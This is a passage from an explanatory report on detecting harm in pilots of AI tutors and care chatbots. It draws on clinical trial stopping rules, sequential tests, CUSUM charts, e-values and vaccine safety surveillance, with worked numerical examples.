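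The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men in the 1970s and published her results in 1978. About two-thirds of those who had received help said it had done them good. But they were more likely than the comparison group to have committed more than one crime, to show signs of alcoholism and to have had a serious mental illness, and they had died younger. McCord compared many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but she found no sign of the expected benefit. She suggested, as one possible explanation, that the boys had come to depend on their counsellors and struggled without them. This is similar to the emotional dependence on the English list.

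No stopping rule could have caught this harm while the programme was running. Researchers found it only because the study had assigned boys at random, kept their names and left half of them out of the programme. An AI pilot can easily keep a secure list of who had the tool and ask permission to consult school or health records later. Keeping an unexposed group is harder, because once a district gives the tutor to everyone, later researchers have no comparison group. Expanding the pilot class by class, in random order, preserves at least some evidence about delayed harm.

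### Adding up harms and benefits

A tool may do harm in one respect and good in another. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, faced this problem in a trial that gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. Doctors hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease but feared they would cause breast cancer.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring board prepared. Statisticians invented sets of results, some better and some worse than expected, and asked each member whether they would stop or continue the trial, or could not decide. The answers showed that members cared most about heart disease and breast cancer, and the statisticians wrote the stopping rules to match.

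They also created a global index, which recorded the time until each woman had the first of eight events: heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, cancer of the womb lining, bowel cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. The board would consider stopping for harm only if the results for a single disease crossed the boundary set for it and the index also suggested overall harm. The rules required stronger evidence of benefit than of harm because the volunteers were mostly healthy and had more to lose, as is true of most pupils in a tutoring pilot.

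In spring 2002 the breast cancer statistic stood at −3.19, well past its boundary of −2.32, and the index agreed. These figures measure the difference between the groups in standard errors, with negative values meaning harm, and the boundaries allowed for repeated testing. The board recommended stopping about three years early. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* gives the balance for every 10,000 women treated for a year:

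- 7 more heart disease events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lung and 8 more breast cancers
- 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures
- 19 more events on the global index.

The index made a decision possible when the separate results conflicted, but it depended on some debatable choices. It counted a hip fracture the same as a death. MDedge objected that it also left out relief from hot flushes, the most common reason for taking the hormones. That objection is fair when deciding whether a woman with severe symptoms should take them, but the omission matters less here because the trial tested whether healthy women should take them to prevent disease.

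The designers of the monitoring plan also expected hormones to act slowly, so their statistic gave little weight to differences in the first years, but the heart problems came early. When signs of them appeared, the board asked for an unweighted statistic as well, and from 2000 it had the investigators warn participants. A threshold can miss harm if it is applied too soon, as in Cambridge and Somerville, or if it gives too little weight to early harm.

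An AI pilot could use the index for outcomes that people would be willing to trade against each other, such as exam marks, lost sleep and time away from friends, as long as the sponsor fixes and justifies the weights before seeing results. Missed disclosures of abuse should stay outside the index, because otherwise higher marks across a district could offset an AI tutor's failure to pick up a child's disclosure.

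### Who decides what is tolerable

The people who will use the tool, together with their families, have the best claim to set the threshold. Statisticians can calculate how often a rule will trigger, but they have no special authority on how many residents may be distressed in exchange for a quieter lounge. A sponsor shouldn't decide alone, because it gains from a permissive threshold. Monitoring board members are independent, but they usually bear none of the harm.

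Leaving this decision to families has two problems. Many parents, asked in the abstract, would say that no harm is acceptable, but their children's present lessons don't meet that standard either. And relatives of a care home resident may value her being calm more than she does. Invented results like those used in the hormone trial would help with the first problem, because people would have to choose between concrete outcomes. A school could ask pupils, parents, teachers and board members separately: "After one term, marks are slightly higher, 12 more pupils in 1,000 say they see less of their friends, and the tutor has missed one disclosure that a teacher caught. Would you continue?" If parents would stop where the board would continue, the sponsor should find that out before the pilot starts.

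The limit should also be lower where people cannot refuse. The women in the hormone trial had volunteered and could stop taking the pills. A pupil whose whole class uses the tutor has not agreed to take part, so the case for exposing her to extra risk is weaker.

### Harm that an average hides

Even a well-chosen limit can miss harm to one group if it applies only to the average. A companion trial in the Women's Health Initiative tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. A later analysis by age found 19 fewer index events a year per 10,000 women in their fifties, but 51 more among women in their seventies.

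In a pilot, the affected group may be small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils have a learning disability, and a tutor raises the rate of some harm from 10% to 20% among those 50 but leaves it at 10% for everyone else. The overall rate rises from 10% to 10.5%, which no reasonable threshold would catch. Even counting the 50 separately would show only about ten cases where five were expected, and a gap that size occurs by chance fairly often. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the main effect.

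Checking every possible group would raise too many false alarms. With ten independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. It is better for a sponsor to name two or three groups in advance and recruit extra people from them. Each group can then have a low threshold for review, with stronger evidence required to stop the pilot. Luna's layers of vulnerability can help in choosing the groups, but intuition about who is at risk may be wrong, as in the Chinese data, where high-achieving pupils were among those who lost most.

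## How can interim results be reviewed without being misled by chance?

At each interim analysis, a monitoring board compares the people using a tool with a comparison group, and chance alone may produce a difference that looks like harm or benefit. The board can keep these false alarms at a chosen rate by deciding before the first review how large a difference would justify acting.

### Why each look adds false alarms

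Statisticians often divide the difference between two groups by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. The result is called a z-value. If a tool has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers who test their results once, at the end, usually call a value outside that range significant at the 5% level.

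If a board instead tests the results at five evenly spaced reviews and acts the first time z leaves that range, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm when the tool makes no difference. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each review includes the data from earlier ones, so their results tend to agree. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed that with ten reviews the false alarm rate is nearly 20%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also found that testing at the 1.07% level each time would bring the rate back to 5%.

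Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, illustrate the problem with a simulated trial of two treatments that each work for 30% of patients. When 143 patients in each group had finished, the treatment had worked for 29 in one group and 45 in the other, a difference of 11 percentage points that was just significant at the 5% level. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but because the groups were larger, the difference was only 4.5 points, which chance could easily explain.

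Software companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a product. In simulations from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, checking results twice without adjustment raised the false alarm rate above 8%, and checking four times raised it above 11%. An AI developer who checks a dashboard every day would have a much higher false alarm rate, and needs methods designed for continuous checking.

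### Three stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary corrects for repeated looks at the data by requiring a larger difference than a single test would. The table gives the z-values that three common boundaries require at five evenly spaced reviews.

| Review | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
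| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every review, which makes it the easiest of the three to cross early. At the final review, however, a z-value of 2.2 is not significant, though it would be in a trial with a single test. Researchers can compensate with a larger trial. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a blood cancer trial, gives the required size as 838 patients with a Pocock-type boundary and 702 with an O'Brien-Fleming one.

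The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and close to the usual standard at the end. At review *k* of five, it equals 2.04 × √(5/*k*). In a comparison of two groups' test marks, the gap between their total marks must therefore reach the same size at every review to cross the boundary. The first review covers only a fifth of the pupils, so the average difference per pupil must be five times as large as at the final review.

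Haybittle-Peto is the simplest boundary. To stop early, the board requires a difference of at least three standard errors at any interim review. It uses the ordinary 1.96 at the end, and the overall false alarm rate rises only slightly above 5%. The exact interim threshold varies between trials. Howe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, describe a trial of 1,000 patients with septic shock that had one interim analysis, halfway through. To stop for benefit, the board needed a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.005, meaning a 0.5% probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments are equally good.

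### When the board meets on an unplanned date

These boundaries assume that the board knows in advance how many reviews it will hold and when. In a school pilot, a strike may delay the tests, or a news report about the tutor may prompt an extra meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem with the spending function, which fixes how much of the total false alarm rate the board may have used by each stage.

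Progress is measured by the information fraction, *t*, which is the amount of outcome data collected so far divided by the amount planned. If α is the false alarm rate allowed in one direction, the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function is

α(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(*c*/√*t*)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and *c* is chosen so that the whole of α is spent when *t* = 1. For 2.5% in each direction, *c* is 2.24. A Pocock-type function, α × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*), spends the budget much sooner. The next table adds both directions together.

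| Information collected | Spent, O'Brien-Fleming type | Spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At each review, the statistician calculates how much more of the total allowed false-positive risk can be used and sets the boundary accordingly. This calculation requires the dates of past reviews but not future ones, so the board can add or move a meeting. For example, if the first review was planned for when 50% of the data was available but takes place at 53%, the O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary drops from 2.96 to 2.87.

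The method keeps the false alarm rate exact only if the board does not let the results influence when it meets. The board can add a meeting because of a news report without affecting that rate, but adding one because of a worrying trend in its own data makes the rate imprecise. A board that suspects serious harm should still meet, because protecting children from injury matters more than keeping the rate exact.

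### Why harm and benefit need different boundaries

Boards usually accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) argue that this gap should depend on how widely the treatment is already used. If a treatment is new and little used, a moderately bad trend may be enough to stop the trial, because patients lose little when it ends. If doctors already prescribe the treatment widely, a trial that stops on weak evidence may not persuade them to give it up.

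One example is MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure, which doctors had feared might be dangerous for these patients. The trial could stop early for benefit if the results reached 3.5 standard errors. The boundary for harm was lower, at 2.6 standard errors at first and 2.3 by the end. This did not prevent the trial from showing a benefit, and the results crossed that boundary halfway through.

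But the harm boundary can be too low. In ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol in 16,000 heart attack patients, early deaths were higher with the drug by two standard errors. A rule that stopped at 1.96 standard errors in either direction would have ended the trial with the wrong answer. The board let it continue, and it ended with 15% fewer deaths among patients who received the drug. In a trial of hormones for women with heart disease, the treated women had 1.8 times the comparison group's risk of heart disease after a year, but by four years the risks were almost equal.

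Baqui, Shahidullah and colleagues (2025), in *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign*, set separate rules for safety and efficacy. The trial enrolled 7,001 infants under two months old in six countries. Each had one sign of a possible serious bacterial infection, such as fever, but a low risk of dying. Half were assigned to a week of antibiotic injections in hospital. The others were assigned to two days of injections, followed by a week of oral antibiotics at home.

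The monitoring board reviewed safety every three months, with deaths as the main outcome. A safety difference significant at the 5% level could justify stopping. To stop for efficacy, the board needed a p-value below an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which was 0.00005 after a quarter of the infants had enrolled, 0.0039 after half and 0.0184 after three-quarters.

Enrolment lasted 34 months, long enough for about eleven quarterly reviews. Over that many reviews, the safety rule had roughly a one in five chance of signalling a difference at some point even if the two treatments were equally safe. That risk of a false alarm is high, but it is defensible for infant deaths if the board responds to an alarm by examining the cases rather than automatically stopping the trial.

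The result also shows why a safety rule should be able to detect harm in either group. By day 15, 23 infants had died in the hospital group, which received the standard treatment, and nine had died in the home treatment group. Overall rates of poor outcomes, including new or lasting signs of infection, were almost identical, at 7.8% and 7.7%. The difference in deaths would have been significant in a single test at the end, but Baqui and colleagues do not report whether it had crossed the safety threshold earlier. In an AI pilot, the board should likewise be able to find that the pupils or patients without the tool are worse off.

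Some trials, such as the septic shock trial, have no numerical rule for harm, so their boards must rely on judgement. This leaves a board free to respond to an unexpected problem, but it also makes it easier for a sponsor to argue that a bad trend is not yet bad enough.

### How a board stopped the arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. After a pilot study found no major toxicity, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing three of the drugs against a placebo in June 1987.

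In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman describe how the monitoring board changed the trial's stopping rules before enrolment began. The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which could detect only benefit. The board tightened the standard for benefit and added a matching boundary for harm, though nobody expected to need the harm boundary. The board called it advisory so that it could act before the results crossed it.

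In September 1988 the board reviewed the first results, with the treatments labelled X and Y. Three of 576 patients on X had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on Y. The members decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number expected by the end, were too few to act on, and they did not ask which treatment was which. The difference had already crossed the boundary for harm, but some deaths had not yet reached the database. With complete records the count would have been 10 on X and 22 on Y, which was still a bad sign but inside the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial that day, the evidence for stopping would have weakened as the missing reports arrived.

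The trend then grew worse. The trial's data centre alerted the sponsor in January 1989, and in March the board learned which group was taking the drugs and asked for a search for unreported deaths. When it met on 16 and 17 April, the results for all three drugs combined had crossed the harm boundary. Most of the deaths were in the part of the trial testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for which *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these figures:

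| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The board recommended dropping both drugs and told the sponsor the same day. The investigators heard the next day.

An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would probably not have stopped the trial at that meeting. With only about 15% of the expected deaths recorded, it would have required a difference of more than five standard errors, and the difference in arrhythmia deaths and arrests was 3.7 by a rough calculation. The board's boundary was easier to cross early on. The strictness that makes O'Brien-Fleming attractive for judging benefit is a serious fault when it is used to judge harm in a pilot with vulnerable people.

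The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because few patients taking it had died and its results were slightly favourable. Before being assigned to a drug or placebo, every patient had taken an active drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. More patients than expected seemed to die in this period, but the board had noticed that there was no comparison group, so in the redesigned trial patients received either moricizine or a placebo for the first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks, and the board recommended ending the trial.

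A school or care home could make the same mistake by treating the first weeks with an AI tool as a settling-in period and counting harm only afterwards. Convenient measures can also mislead. The drugs affected heartbeats as their makers promised, and the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment raised practice marks, but in both cases the outcome that mattered got worse.

### A school pilot with 100 classes

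Suppose a district tests an AI tutor in 100 classes of 30 pupils. The classes join in five waves of 20, and in each wave ten classes use the tutor and ten do not. Every class takes a supervised test after one term. After each wave, the monitoring board reviews all the results so far.

Because pupils in the same class resemble each other, these 3,000 provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated people would. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in marks that lies between classes. Here it is 0.15. For classes of *m* pupils and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the loss of information is given by the design effect:

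1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 29 × 0.15 = 5.35

Dividing 3,000 by 5.35 gives about 560, so the pilot is about as informative as a trial that assigned 560 unrelated pupils individually. Adding pupils to each class would hardly help. Doubling the class size to 60 would double the total to 6,000 but raise the equivalent number only to about 610. Doubling the number of classes instead would raise it to about 1,120.

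Ignoring the classes would mislead the board more than repeated looks at the data would. An analyst who treated all 3,000 pupils as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.3. The false alarm rate would then be about 40%, even with a single test at the end.

Now suppose the tutor lowers marks by 0.2 standard deviations, twice the loss suggested earlier as a trigger for review. With about 280 equivalent pupils in each group, the standard error at the end is √(2/280), or 0.0845 standard deviations, so the expected final z-value is 0.2/0.0845, or 2.37. The expected z-value at review *k* is 2.37 × √(*k*/5). The table shows losses as positive values.

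| Review | Classes tested | Expected z | Looser harm boundary | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.06 | 1.645 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.50 | 1.645 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.83 | 1.645 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.12 | 1.645 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.37 | 1.645 | 2.04 |

The looser boundary, 1.645, is the value for a single one-sided test at the 5% level. The expected z-value crosses it at the third review, but crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary only at the fifth, when every class has finished, and never reaches Pocock's 2.41. If the board stops the pilot after the third wave, 600 pupils avoid using a tutor that would have set them back.

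Actual results will vary around these expected values. At the third review, the chance of exceeding the boundary is 57% with the looser rule and 21% with O'Brien-Fleming. Even at the last review, O'Brien-Fleming would miss this loss more than a third of the time.

The looser boundary gives more false alarms. A 1969 table by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe gives a 26% chance that the z-value will exceed 1.645 in either direction at least once in five reviews. About half of those false alarms would be in the direction of harm, so the board would wrongly signal harm in about 13% of pilots of a harmless tutor. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, it would do so in 2.5%. A constant harm boundary of 2.12 would limit these false alarms to 5% of pilots, and the expected z-value at the fourth review is very close to 2.12.

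A good compromise would be to pause new classes at 1.645 while the board examines the results, and to recommend ending the pilot at 2.12. One harmless tutor in eight would then be delayed, which seems acceptable for a tool that pupils cannot easily refuse. These thresholds are based on the normal curve and are slightly too low for the first review, when the board has only 20 classes to compare, so the statistician should raise them for that review.

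The example also depends on the classes joining in waves. If all 100 started together and took five tests during the year, every review would include the same pupils and teachers. The later tests would add much less information than is assumed in the table, though they could show whether the loss was growing.

### Rules based on probabilities

A board may also want to stop a pilot because the tool is unlikely to help. The board can calculate the conditional power, which is the chance that the final result will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining participants. Ciolino and colleagues put the usual threshold for stopping at 10% to 20%. Stopping only for this reason does not raise the risk of wrongly declaring a tool effective, though it may mean abandoning one that works. England's promise to drop its AI tutors if they do not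 work would be clearer if it included such a threshold.

A Bayesian rule is based directly on the probability of harm. Before the pilot, the board sets out how likely it considers different effects, which is called a prior, and it updates these probabilities as results arrive. In the school example, it might agree to pause if the probability that the tutor lowers marks rises above 90%.

Suppose the third review shows a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. If the prior is centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability that the tutor lowers marks is about 95%, so the board pauses the pilot. If the prior is more optimistic, centred on the 0.1 gain of a typical school programme with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability is only 69%, and the pilot continues. The same test results can lead to opposite decisions depending on the prior, so the developer should not choose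 it.

Priors are most useful when good earlier evidence exists. The heart drug vesnarinone had seemed to work very well in a small trial, where 13 patients died on one dosage and 33 on placebo. When deaths began to rise among patients taking the drug in a larger trial, Bayesian methods helped the board weigh the new results against the old. The larger trial ended with 292 deaths on that dosage and 242 on placebo.

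DeMets and colleagues point out that repeated looks at interim data can produce false claims under Bayesian methods too. Before adopting a Bayesian stopping rule, the statistician should simulate many pilots of a harmless tool and count how often the rule would stop them.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate benefits?

A trial is most likely to cross a boundary for benefit when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. To measure this exaggeration, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, all addressing the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. At that ratio, if the other trials found that a treatment prevented 20% of bad outcomes, the stopped trials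 would typically find that it prevented 43%.

The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected in letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor called it a logical error to compare trials that stopped early with those that continued, because a trial's own results determine whether it stops early. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes similarly argued that if several trials test the same treatment, those whose results look best by chance will tend to stop early, so the two groups will differ even if the combined estimate from all the trials is correct. They warned that leaving the stopped trials out of a combined estimate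 would bias it.

The critics are right that 0.71 overstates the problem. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied by citing their other analysis, which compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. They argued that 0.85 might understate the problem, because a striking early result can discourage other researchers from running the trials that would correct it.

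A later simulation avoids the dispute because its creators knew the true effects. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials and selected those that would have stopped for benefit halfway through. The true reduction in risk was typically about two-thirds of the observed reduction, and the treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of these trials. When a trial stops early for benefit, the treatment therefore usually helps, but by less than observed. They also found that trials needed about 250 events to keep the exaggeration below five percentage points, whether or not they stopped early.

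Susan Ellenberg, DeMets and Thomas Fleming agreed in their letter that early stopping tends to inflate the estimated benefit, but said statisticians can correct for this. They thought it wrong to keep assigning patients to an inferior treatment just to measure a life-saving benefit more precisely. Edward Korn and colleagues gave the example of a trial of radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer, in which 30% of patients who received it were alive after three years and none of the others were.

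This argument is strong for cancer treatment but weak for most AI pilots. Pupils in the comparison group lose little by waiting another term for an AI tutor that raises marks, and the district gets a better estimate of the gain before it signs a contract. Waiting also keeps an unexposed group for longer, which makes it easier to detect any harm that takes time to appear.

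## How can harm be tracked between reviews and after the AI changes?

Stopping boundaries are designed for a few planned reviews of a treatment that stays the same. But an AI system logs every conversation, and its supplier can replace the model overnight. If a care chatbot starts upsetting residents a week after a board meeting, the board may not see the results for another six months. Some statistical methods update the evidence after every user, so they can trigger an alert between meetings.

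### A running score for a care chatbot

The oldest of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a care company will accept a chatbot if 1% of its users have a harmful event, but not if 3% do. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 1%, and a 10% chance of missing a true rate of 3%. For each user, the statistician compares how likely the outcome would be at the two rates and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running score:

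- a user with a harmful event adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.099
- a user without one subtracts 0.0204, because ln(0.97/0.99) is −0.0204.

The alarm sounds at ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Here 0.90 is the chance of a correct alarm and 0.05 the chance of a false one.

| Harmful event | User number | Users without an event so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 19 | 0.71 |
| Second | 45 | 43 | 1.32 |
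| Third | 70 | 67 | 1.93 |
| Fourth | 90 | 86 | 2.64 |
| Fifth | 110 | 105 | 3.35 |

The fifth event sets off the alarm, as three events among the first 22 users would have. If the true rate is 3%, the test needs about 200 users on average, while a single test at the end with the same error rates would need nearly 400.

Wald's test also has a lower limit, here −2.25, at which the company would accept the chatbot and stop counting. The score gets there after 111 users without an event. Stopping then suits a factory inspecting a batch of goods, but a chatbot that was safe in March may not be safe in June. If the company keeps counting instead, each user without an event lowers the score further. After 400 such users the score would be −8.2, so low that even ten harmful events in a row would not trigger the alarm.

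A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version that also adjusts for each patient's risk. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of harm, an event adds 0.67 to the score for a resident with an expected risk of 2%, but only 0.51 for one with an expected risk of 20%. However, a CUSUM will eventually sound a false alarm. If the alarm is set at a score of 2.89, a chatbot with an acceptable 1% rate of harm would trigger a false alarm roughly once every 2,500 users.

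### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Wald's error rates depend on the company following a stopping rule fixed in advance. The e-value, a newer measure of evidence, does not require this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the e-value as a gambler's winnings.

The e-value is the money she would have at any moment if she started with £1 and bet, one user after another, that the chatbot is worse than acceptable. Wald's score is the logarithm of the e-value. If she bets on a rate of 3%, each harmful event triples her money and each user without one reduces it by about 2%. The odds are fair if the true rate is 1%, because she then breaks even on average (0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1). In the example, she has £14 after the fourth event and more than £28 after the fifth.

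For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm sounds when she has £20, which is £1 divided by 0.05. If a chatbot with a 1% rate gave her more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, she could plan to leave the game at that point and would take home more than £1 on average. No plan for leaving a fair game can achieve that, so the chance is at most one in 20 however long she plays. This is Ville's inequality.

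A board can therefore check the e-value every day, call a meeting because the trend looks bad, or extend a pilot that was due to end, and the false alarm rate still holds. With spending functions, the rate is exact only if the results do not influence when the board meets.

This freedom requires a somewhat higher alarm threshold. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a board that commits to an end date can use a lower threshold, but may lose control of the false alarm rate if it continues past that date.

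The gambler also has to choose which rate to bet on. If she bets on 3% and the true rate is 1.5%, she slowly loses money, and the alarm will probably never sound even though the chatbot causes 50% more harm than the company accepts. She can reduce this problem by spreading her £1 over several rates, as long as she fixes the shares before seeing any data.

E-values don't correct for a wrong baseline. If pupils are more distressed every exam season and the baseline ignores this, the e-value will rise in May even if the AI tutor is harmless. A comparison group observed over the same weeks is a better safeguard than any refinement of the test.

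### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) report in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that statisticians later tested whether a CUSUM of his patients' deaths could have exposed him. The chart would have signalled a problem at the end of 1985, a month before his 65th victim died, by the public inquiry's count. But nobody could have run it then, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual doctors' patients.

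Researchers then applied the method to 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the threshold, including Shipman. Many of the deaths among the other 11 doctors' patients were in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts to decide which doctors to look at more closely, and investigating cautiously before blaming anyone. A pilot of an AI tutor could produce the same kind of alarm if a school gave the tutor mainly to pupils who were already struggling.

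English hospitals have received monthly CUSUM alerts about deaths since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that the alerts were critical in starting the investigation that found severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

### Weekly tests of new vaccines

Vaccine surveillance is a closer precedent for AI because it tracks harm while the product is already in wide use. In 1998 and 1999, more than 500,000 American infants received a new rotavirus vaccine before it was withdrawn over a link to bowel obstruction. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health plans, later began testing its records every week. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that these tests found that children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had twice the risk of seizures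 as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. Federal advice changed to recommend separate injections for the first dose.

The network began with Wald's test, which produced contradictory results for one vaccine. The same data could lead to an alarm or an all-clear depending on how large an increase in risk the researchers had chosen to look for. The gambler who bets on 3% when the truth is 1.5% has the same problem. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved it with a version that uses the increase actually seen in the data. If *c* events have occurred and *μ* were expected, and *c* is the larger, the score is

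*μ* − *c* + *c* ln(*c*/*μ*)

If we again assume that about 50 of the 50,000 pupils allowed in New York's high school pilots would go into hospital after self-harm in a normal school year, a test that requires at least three admissions would need an alarm threshold of 3.54 to keep the false alarm rate at 5% over the year. By the time ten admissions were expected, 19 would give a score of 3.20 and 20 would give 3.86, so the twentieth would trigger the alarm. Based on the tables in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015), if the tools doubled the admission rate, the test would raise an alarm after an average of about six weeks in a 36-week school year. If they raised the rate by half, the test would detect the increase 83% of the time, after an average of about 14 weeks.

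Without a minimum number of events, the test can signal harm after a single early case. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring three to six events before it can signal. In their calculations, this made the test more likely to detect a doubled risk and usually quicker to do so, because preventing signals on the first few events allows a lower threshold later. A minimum makes sense for hospital admissions, but not for failures that should pause a pilot the first time they happen.

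The network's experience also shows that a baseline can shift. In an early test on old records, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier studies had found the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over time. When the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

Even a well-run system raises false alarms. The weekly tests signalled a possible excess of strokes after Covid-19 vaccination in 2022–23 and again in 2023–24. Su (2025), in *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation*, reports that slower, less biased analyses did not confirm the excess, including a government study of 7.6 million older people vaccinated in 2023–24. An AI pilot also needs a slower second check, and its charter should specify who acts during that check.

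### Who labels the conversations?

These systems count deaths, seizures and strokes, which doctors have already recorded. No comparable record exists when a chatbot responds badly to a user who needs help, so someone has to find that conversation among thousands of harmless ones and label it.

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 conversations are real crises, and that a detector flags 95% of crises (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of other conversations (its specificity). It will find nine or ten of the crises but also flag about 1,000 of the other 99,990 conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be real. If staff need three minutes to read each flagged conversation, reading them all will take about 50 hours.

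That may be worth the time for protecting individuals, but raw flag counts are useless for tracking the rate of harm. If the number of crises doubled from 10 to 20, total flags would rise from about 1,010 to 1,020, which is well within normal variation. If an update to the detector lowered its specificity from 99% to 98.5%, there would be 500 more flags with no change in the number of crises. The running score should include only cases that a person has confirmed.

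Checking what the detector misses is harder still. Even if it missed half the crises, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have only about a 5% chance of containing a missed crisis. Evaluators would learn more by sending the system invented crisis messages and by asking staff and families about incidents the detector never flagged.

How quickly a monitor detects risk also matters. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures how far a conversation has gone, on average, when a monitor correctly raises an alarm. A detector that recognises suicidal users only in their last message would score highly on sensitivity but do little to help them.

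The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the shortage of labels as a central problem. It cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. In many hospitals, clinicians check a tool's average performance by hand and only occasionally, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

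The paper proposes two stages of formal testing. Hospitals would first test whether the patients or their conditions had changed since the tool's release, which they could partly do without labels. If so, they would test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerable amount set in advance, and look for the groups of patients most affected. For the second stage, they could save effort by labelling only the most informative cases, or by using an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days, in place of a later one.

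This is a sensible way to limit the use of expensive labels when the model stays fixed and the patients change. It works less well when the supplier changes the model, because the patients and their conditions may stay the same, and the first stage would then detect no change. Dolin and colleagues also restrict their proposal to predictive tools, such as risk scores, and say it does not yet cover chatbots.

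### When can logs show that a tool is safe?

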